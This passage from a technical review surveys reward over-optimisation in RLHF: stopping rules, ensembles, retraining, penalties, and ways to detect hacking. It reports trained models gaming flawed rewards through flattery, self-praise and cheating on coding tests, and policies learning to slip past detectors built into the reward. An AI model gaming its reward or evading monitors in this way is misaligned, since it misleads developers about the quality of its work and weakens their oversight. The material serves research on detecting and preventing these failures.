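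Skalse and colleagues had shown that there is almost always some small change in policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The geometry helps explain when training is likely to make such a change.

It also leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, and training is currently moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. The proxy is then rising at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement, and the true reward falls if that exceeds 90 degrees. This happens exactly when

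$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For $\theta = 30°$, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

The rule is cautious because it can stop training while the true reward is still rising. Suppose training meets a face that turns it 70 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so the proxy now rises at 34% of its maximum rate. A true reward 30 degrees from the proxy could be as little as 40 degrees from the direction of movement, and rise quickly, or as much as 100 degrees from it, and fall. The developer doesn't know which, so the rule stops training in both cases.

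Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The developer would need a reliable upper limit on $\theta$, since the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger. The occupancy measure also takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large system, and $d$ cannot replace the distance between occupancy measures. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to KL, so it rose faster and faster per unit of $d$. A rule that stops training when this growth slows would never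 have stopped the run.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to improve the reward model so that training can go further. Pre-training a larger one is expensive, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a small model instead. The copies used the same comparisons and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. If one copy scores a bad response too highly, the others may not.

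The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but one large error can still dominate the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and a multiplier of 0.5 worked best. In the made-up example below, one model greatly overrates a flattering answer.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
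|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 2.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Honest answer | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Averaging picks the flattering answer, and the other two rules pick the honest one.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-$N$ with up to 12,500 responses, averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped, but worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed none with either clean or flipped labels. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

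In PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The KL penalty was therefore more useful as a supplement to a better reward model than on its own.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pre-trained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two with different pre-training scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot replies.

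Ensembles whose members differed in pre-training worked best. For best-of-$N$ summaries with the largest reward models, a still larger reward model scored the summary these ensembles selected above the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pre-training and 85.3% for single reward models. That evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

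Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with most of its members individually. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. The reward models had therefore all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, rather than simply copying an obvious bias in the labels. Similarly, training with the ensemble doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers.

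The two teams also disagree about worst-case scoring. Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the alternatives, while averaging usually did about as well as any other method. The results may differ because the five models of Coste and colleagues made larger individual errors, particularly when trained on flipped labels. Worst-case scoring did slightly better than averaging for the smaller reward models on one of the summary tasks, which fits this explanation.

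Taking the lowest score in the ensemble can also fail because only the differences between a Bradley–Terry model's scores are meaningful. One member might always give the lowest score because all its scores are shifted down, and the other four would then have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

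Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, small trainable add-ons to a shared network (LoRA), or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The reward models in these designs all start from the same pre-trained model or closely related ones, so they probably lack the diversity that helped most in the experiments with separate pre-training.

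### Retraining between rounds

Developers can also update the reward model as training proceeds, by collecting labels on the policy's new responses, retraining the reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score is higher by

$$b\,d\,\log k.$$

For a fixed total distance, the second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$.

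*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs each round. In the first round, gold scores collapsed to below zero beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high KL in the versions that restarted each round from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in every design.

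The best version trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far. Part of its advantage was having more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the end. But versions that used only the latest 1,000 also did much better than in the first round, so labelling the policy's current responses helped too.

Restarting each round from the original policy was important, because continuing from the last policy, as the formula assumes, worked badly. Policies that had over-optimised in an early round rarely recovered, even with a better reward model, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst runs still did not recover. A developer who plans to retrain should therefore keep the original policy and not count on later rounds to undo earlier over-optimisation.

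### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed two changes to the KL penalty. They start from a proxy that has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. For any policy that only does things the original policy sometimes does, they proved that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

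where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of how far the policy has moved. Suppose it equals 1 and the proxy has gained 0.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must have gained at least 0.37. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee shrinks to 0.07. If the right-hand side is negative, the true reward may still have improved, but there is no guarantee.

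The first change is to penalise chi-squared divergence instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of how much likelier each behaviour has become, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 1,000 times likelier counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the chi-squared average. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out the policies behind catastrophic Goodhart. The policy that earned an extra 15 points from extremely rare errors at a KL of 0.0024 has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 million.

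The second change is to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose in each. This matters when small differences between actions add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose almost the same actions as the original, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

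Training on that proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599 (all rewards are in thousands). A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but didn't improve the reward, which ended at −73.4. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalising situations also gave the best results in the other three non-language environments.

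The evidence for chatbots is weaker. When a chatbot writes one response per prompt, the prompt is the only situation, so the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent and only the choice between chi-squared and KL remains. The original policy's gold score was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave a score of 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs with different random seeds, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

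These results don't contradict the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues compared finished runs, and the run without a penalty had gone far past its peak, so stopping it earlier might have helped as much as adding a penalty. Penalising changes in the situations a model encounters can help more with agents and long conversations, where earlier actions affect what the model faces next.

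### Newer methods and models

Some developers avoid a separate reward model by training the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the policy's probabilities as an implicit reward. A response's reward increases as its probability rises relative to the reference model, and training widens the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses.

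Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As they loosened the limit on KL, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones rose and then fell. Some of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with loose limits peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

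The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$N$ curve, fitted about equally well. The results support a rise and fall in quality but don't show which formula is right. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have used the usual training statistics to decide when to stop.

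*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the gold-model experiment with more recent models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The aim was to find how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe simply.

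They first derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL of at most $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses relevant to any given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

While $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, the limit grows in proportion to $d = \sqrt{K}$, which matches the early part of the older curves. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. The useful amount of KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by about 2.3 nats. The formula doesn't give a usable absolute limit, because nobody knows $p$ for a real chatbot.

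In the experiments, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. But for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

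The older account therefore still holds in part, since early gains grow roughly with $d$ and more data moves the peak. But Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not the decline after it. They trained no policies, using instead best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning. The best-of-$N$ tests stopped at 8,192 responses, a KL of about 8. These results don't justify using the old coefficients for reinforcement learning on a current model.

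When a language model grades responses according to written instructions, its rewards need separate measurement. Such a judge may have learned from no comparisons, so $M$ has no clear meaning, and the judge's errors may depend on how the instructions are worded. A developer can still draw its curve in the same way, by having people or a judge with different weaknesses score the policy's responses at several distances.

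### From one reward to a weighted sum

Several of these results should still apply when feedback is one of three terms in the objective. A better reward model, a diverse ensemble or fresh labels should reduce the feedback term's errors whatever the other terms are. Errors that all members of an ensemble share remain a problem.

A numerical limit is much less likely to carry over. KL measures the policy's total movement and doesn't show which term caused it. Suppose a developer finds that they can safely optimise the feedback term alone up to a KL of 25. In the full run, learning to solve maths problems might move the policy most of that distance without exploiting the feedback term, and the limit would then stop training too soon. The limit could also be too loose, because the goal and constraint terms push the policy towards kinds of responses that may be missing from the reward model's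 training data, where a small movement could expose large errors.

Setting a limit on the feedback score itself avoids the first of these problems, but the safe score can also change when other terms are added to training. Suppose a chatbot can earn up to 1.5 points of feedback by being more thorough, and can earn more only by flattery. Each point from thoroughness adds 1 to true quality, and each point from flattery subtracts 1. If feedback is the only term, the score is safe up to 1.5, at which point quality has also risen by 1.5. Now add a length limit that leaves room for only 0.5 points of thoroughness. A feedback score of 1.5 then requires a full point of flattery, and quality ends up 0.5 below where it started. The length limit has lowered the safe score from 1.5 to 0.5, although the reward model hasn't changed.

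Other terms can also raise the limit if they penalise flattery more than the learned term rewards it. So the developer has to measure the limit in runs that include all the terms, at roughly the weights planned for the final run, and measure it again if those weights change.

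## Detecting over-optimisation during training

A limit that a developer measures in advance can be wrong for the actual run, so the developer also needs to detect over-optimisation during training. The total reward is little help because training raises it whether the responses are improving or the policy is exploiting an error. In Yuan and colleagues' maths run, the total reward rose while accuracy fell.

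Detecting over-optimisation requires evidence other than the score. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that an evaluator reduces many features of a response to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

The easiest evidence to collect comes from logging the goal, constraint and feedback terms separately. These logs show crowding out, where one term rises as another falls, but not an exploit that leaves the other terms unchanged. A measure kept out of the reward, such as a benchmark or human ratings, can detect that exploit if it doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o did share them. Counting a suspected shortcut is also easy and would have revealed the rising rate of "bye" in Meta's chatbot, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. The reward model's internal representations, the numbers it computes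 on the way to a score, are another source of evidence, since they may differ between two responses with the same score.

### A reward with a known flaw

In an ordinary run nobody knows the true quality of the responses, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came at the right time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a flaw in the reward themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, a language model judges each response against written criteria, and a second judge looks for one irrelevant feature. The reward is

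$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the planted bias.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. They tried four biases on each dataset, one per run, with $\alpha$ at 0.5. The biases favoured particular words, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise, such as a final claim that the answer meets every requirement.

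The onset of hacking was dated using two measures. The first, the reward gap, is the average difference between the full reward and the clean score. Because the second judge's score $b$ is either 0 or 1, the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of responses in which that judge finds the feature. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.1 means the judge finds it in 20% of responses. The second measure is the share of high-scoring responses (a total of at least 0.99) that use the shortcut, according to fixed text-matching rules. Requiring both to rise avoids counting a feature that was already common but wasn't yet earning much reward.

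The team smoothed both measures over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 combinations gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both measures pass their thresholds. The team reported the most frequent candidate as the onset, with a range from the earliest candidate to the latest.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The benchmark in the last column is HealthBench for the models trained on medical questions and IFBench, another instruction-following test, for the rest.

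| Dataset and shortcut | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

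Training without a planted bias gave 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, so the hacked models lost between 3 and 11 points. Two of the hacked models still beat the original model's 42.8 on HealthBench, so a developer with no clean run for comparison would have seen an improvement and missed the loss.

Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark, was misleading in a different way. The VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on it, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as judge, and the team suspects that this judge rewarded some of the same shortcuts.

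The clean score also has limits. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the clean score is part of the reward, training can also exploit the clean judge's errors. The gap does not reveal these errors, because they appear in both quantities being compared and cancel out.

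### Why some shortcuts appear early

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common among successful responses. For example, if a shortcut appears in 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58.

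The shortcuts with the lowest ratios appeared last. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut often accompanies good answers, training reinforces both, so the shortcut starts to become more common before its own bonus has much effect. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

Six runs are a small sample, and the pattern held less well when the team repeated the HealthBench word bias and the VerInstruct format bias with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0. At both values, the format shortcut had the higher odds ratio but appeared nearly 200 steps later than the word shortcut.

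No hacking appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. The team thinks these features were too rare for the policy to learn that they increased the reward, and expects that hacking would appear with much longer training. It did not test this, so the absence of hacking in these two runs doesn't show that either reward was safe.

### What a smaller weight changed

The same additional runs show what happens when a developer changes the weight on a flawed term.

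| | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words: onset step | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| Steps for the shortcut to go from 20% to 60% | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| VerInstruct, format: onset step | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| Steps for the shortcut to go from 20% to 30% | 140 | 140 | 143 |

A smaller weight made a shortcut appear later but had much less effect on how fast it then spread. The format shortcut spread at the same speed at every weight. The word shortcut spread somewhat more slowly at a weight of 0.3, but doubling from 0.5 to 1.0 made no clear difference.

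The researchers attribute the speed to how hard the shortcut is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%. GRPO probably also contributes, because the weight cancels whenever the responses to a prompt differ only in the shortcut.

Even the delay is uncertain for the format bias, because the share of high-scoring responses with the format reached 20% at about step 170 for all three weights. If the team used the same gap thresholds throughout, a gap of 0.08 required the shortcut in 27% of responses at $\alpha = 0.3$ but only 8% at $\alpha = 1.0$, which would make the onset look earlier at the larger weight. The delay is more convincing for the word bias, whose share reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80.

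Reducing the feedback weight may delay an exploit without giving a developer much more time to react once it appears. The word shortcut went from a fifth of high-scoring responses to three fifths in under 30 steps, so a check every 100 steps could miss the whole rise. The team did not test weights below 0.3, where the bias might have stayed too weak to exploit.

Onset also depends on the rest of the training recipe and on chance. *SimHack* (2026) introduces a simulator that predicts, without running the training, when detectable hacking will begin. Its median error was 11.3% in a study of 33 recipes. Generating more responses per prompt and ordering the prompts from easy to hard each made hacking begin earlier. The simulator's predictions could help a developer decide when to start checking for hacking more often.

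### Finding the onset from training logs

Most developers have no clean score for comparison, so Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could find when over-optimisation began from an ordinary training log, which contains the step, prompt, response, total score and scoring criteria. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses which shortcut the model learned, writes code to count how often it appears at different steps, and then narrows down when the count begins to rise.

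The best version found hacking in all six runs. In five of them, it dated the onset to within 16 steps of the reference. For the VerInstruct format bias, it was 82 steps late, though still inside the range of 301 to 443. Each run cost about five cents to analyse. General-purpose coding agents also found all six cases but dated them less accurately. One placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench 302 steps too early because it mistook growing length for the exploit.

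Simpler monitors did much worse. They examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, using the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. They missed over-optimisation in three of the six runs, all three on HealthBench, and giving them the total score didn't help. A polite closing phrase looks harmless in a single response, and can be recognised as a sign of over-optimisation only from its increasing frequency across steps.

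Comparing only the beginning and end of a run can reveal hacking but not when it started. An agent that did this in an early trial correctly reported hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the log, instead of step 116.

These results are weaker evidence about live monitoring. The agent had the whole log, including the late steps where the shortcut was obvious, so the test measured how accurately it could date an exploit afterwards, not how soon it would have raised an alarm. All six logs contained hacking, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. Each log also contained only one planted bias, whereas a real reward model is likely to have several flaws that training exploits at once. The team left combinations for future work. Even when the agent got the date right, it could misidentify the shortcut. One version described the warm-tone shortcut as excessive length.

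### Stopping when an outside test declines

When training on a single learned reward, a developer can stop at the estimated peak in quality. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes scoring the model on a downstream test at regular intervals during training, stopping after two consecutive declines, and keeping the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model). The method is designed for cloud platforms where many customers share processors, so that stopping a failing run frees its processors for others.

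The rule was tested in a simulator with 200 training jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the simulated test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the others it kept rising, apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Stopped jobs that were hacking | Hacking jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
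| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| 65% of training completed | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss rule did badly because the simulated training loss levelled off at about the same point in healthy and hacking jobs. The two-decline rule was less accurate when the test was noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the test score, 91% of the jobs it stopped were hacking, and it caught 89% of the hacking jobs. At 0.12, the figures were 81% and 70%. Testing every 5% of training instead of every 15% increased the share of planned compute saved from 10% to 24%, while testing every 30% saved less than 1%.

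Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated curves and did not train a model. The curves suit the rule unusually well, since every hacking job has one clear peak and every healthy job keeps improving. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on real training records.

Real runs often level off, and a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in the test score would then stop many runs that aren't getting worse. If true quality is constant and the noise in each test is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of including two falls. Over six tests, the chance of two consecutive falls somewhere is about 52%. The rule can also miss a real decline. Scores of 80, 78, 79, 76, 77 and 74 never fall twice in a row, so the rule would let that run continue. Comparing each score with the best so far, and requiring a drop larger than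 the noise, would reduce both problems.

A decline in the test score could come from the feedback term crowding out other objectives as easily as from the model exploiting an error in the reward. If the test shares the reward's bias, as Arena-Hard seems to have done, the score may not decline at all.

### Reading the reward model's internal representations

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model whose internal representations make unusual responses easier to find. The model compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. It is trained to make the list predict which response people prefer, with a penalty for other information in the list. The numbers act as coordinates, and responses that differ in ways relevant to preference should lie far apart.

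The team compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled a response as over-optimised if it was needlessly cautious, ignored the user's request or repeated itself. Most of these responses lay far from anything the original model had written.

Their cluster separation index turns this pattern into one number. A program groups the trained policy's responses into clusters and measures the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response by the original model. It then multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, $|C_i|$, and adds up the results:

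$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 4, the index is (90 × 0.1) + (10 × 4) = 49, and the small, distant cluster contributes 40 of that. Because the index is a sum, it grows with the number of responses, so a developer should use the same number each time.

When the team trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on prompts about helpfulness and then stayed high. On all 16 datasets they tried, sudden rises in the index coincided with outliers appearing. They propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

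The method needs InfoRM's compressed representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model were often normal responses. A developer can still train a policy on another reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, but this requires training a second model and running it on test prompts. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects over-optimisation with some delay.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a later version that is easier to interpret, using four models and 15 datasets. It measures how far each response is from the original model's responses, allowing for how much those vary in each direction. It then reports the share of responses so distant that fewer than 1% of the original model's responses would be expected to be as far away. This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

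Both measures detect unfamiliar responses, which aren't always bad. A policy that learns a better way to explain something might also produce outliers, while a needless "bye" might not change a response enough to make it an outlier.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector to recognise exploits of a fixed reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that uses the reward model's internal representations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. It competes with a policy, called the Hacker, that earns reward for scoring highly without being detected.

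The Auditor's examples of good responses are ones that people preferred and that passed a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction, compared with how the preferred response differs from it. The Auditor trains on new exploits as the Hacker finds them.

The team then compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so it barely distinguished the two groups. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4's, based on the text alone, were 0.78 and 0.34.

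In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed while a new policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ sets how severely a low probability cuts the reward. With $\gamma = 2$, a response at the genuine average of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one at the exploit average of 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula assumes positive rewards. If a response scores −2, multiplying by a small number raises its reward, so a developer using ordinary Bradley–Terry scores would have to shift them first.

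The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained" column shows an alternative that used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model instead.

| | Before RL | PPO | PPO, retrained | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

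Helpfulness in the sycophancy experiment was 78.6 with the Auditor, almost the same as the 79.2 from PPO alone. Cheating on coding tests fell by two thirds but remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

The Auditor detected exploits less reliably when they differed from the kind it was trained on. Given a random genuine response and a random exploit of the familiar kind, it gave the genuine one the higher probability about 82% of the time. This fell to 75% to 77% when it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, and to 55% to 62% when it was trained on either of those and tested on coding, or the reverse (guessing would give 50%). The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, and Beigi and colleagues warn that it may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. The "bye" exploit is probably one of these, since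 users' reactions rewarded it.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

In the auditing method's second stage, the Auditor is no longer only a detector. It helps determine what the policy learns, so it has become another learned term. The same happens whenever a developer subtracts a detector's score $D$ from the objective:

$$J' = J - \lambda D.$$

The policy can raise $J'$ by abandoning the exploit or by finding a version that $D$ doesn't detect. The Auditor classified 8.6% of sycophantic exploits as genuine. These exploits keep most of their reward, so training can make them more common. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate at the end.

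*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that in some set-ups the rate of correct responses fell below half that of the original model, and classifies this as a way of hacking the monitor.

Including a detector in the reward can still be worthwhile, as the auditing results show, but its readings then become weaker evidence. Miao and colleagues added a penalty to the reward based on distance from the original responses, and found that the share of outliers stayed low. This was to be expected, because training had pushed that distance down directly. Their comparisons judged by GPT-4 are better evidence. On harmlessness prompts, the Llama 2 model trained with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the one trained without it and lost 16%.

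If a developer uses a detector only to stop a run, the policy gets no reward for evading the detector. Trying many settings and keeping the run with the fewest alarms still selects for evasion to some degree, but far more weakly than penalising every response would.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Before training, choose an outside measure that doesn't share the reward model's likely biases, and keep it out of the reward. Score the starting model several times to see how much the result varies. If the budget allows, do a short run without the feedback term, because a hacked model can still beat the starting model.

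2. Add the text of each response and its training step to the log of separate scores. Every five to ten steps, count the known shortcuts among the high-scoring responses. Also list the words, phrases and formats that have become much more common since the start, since this can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

3. Run the outside measure at regular intervals, with enough examples to detect the loss that matters. If people compare 400 pairs of responses at each checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has to fall by about 7 points between two checkpoints to exceed twice the standard error of the difference. With 1,600 pairs, about 3.5 points is enough.

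4. Pause the run if the outside measure stays clearly below its best value on two successive checks, or if a shortcut spreads quickly. Read responses from before, during and after the change, and ask people to compare old and new ones without knowing which is which. If they prefer the old ones while the feedback score has risen, the policy is probably exploiting an error. If they prefer the new ones but the goal score has fallen, crowding out is more likely. If they like the new ones for a reason the developer doesn't want to reward, the fault lies in what the feedback measures.

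5. Return to a checkpoint from before the change and correct the reward before continuing, since later training rarely repaired an over-optimised policy in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. If the correction puts a detector into the reward, choose a different one to monitor the next run.

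## Holding each term in range with constraints

A weighted objective rewards every increase in every term, so training keeps raising the feedback score after further increases stop being useful. A developer who has estimated where that happens can build the limit into the training problem as a constraint. Training then maximises one quantity, while the other terms only have to reach set values or stay below them. For example, the developer might maximise accuracy while allowing at most 2% unsafe responses and requiring an average feedback score of 0.5.

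The developer still has to choose numbers, but a threshold is easier to interpret than a weight. "At most 2% unsafe" has a clear meaning before training starts, whereas the effect of a safety weight of 0.3 depends on how much the other scores vary.

### How the weights adjust themselves

Write $J_0(\pi)$ for the average value of the quantity to maximise, $J_i(\pi)$ for the average of another term, and $\theta_i$ for the value that term must reach. The problem is

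$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The usual method combines the objective and the conditions in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\mu) = J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i\big(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0.$$

The $\mu$'s are Lagrange multipliers. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. If a term is below its threshold, its bracket is negative and raising its multiplier can lower $L$ without limit, so no policy that misses a threshold can be a solution. If a term is above its threshold, $L$ is lowest when its multiplier is zero. This leaves only $J_0$, so the solution is the policy with the highest $J_0$ among those that satisfy every condition.

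The slope of $L$ with respect to $\mu_i$ is $J_i - \theta_i$. Moving down that slope with step size $\eta$ gives the update

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_i - \eta\,(J_i - \theta_i)\big).$$

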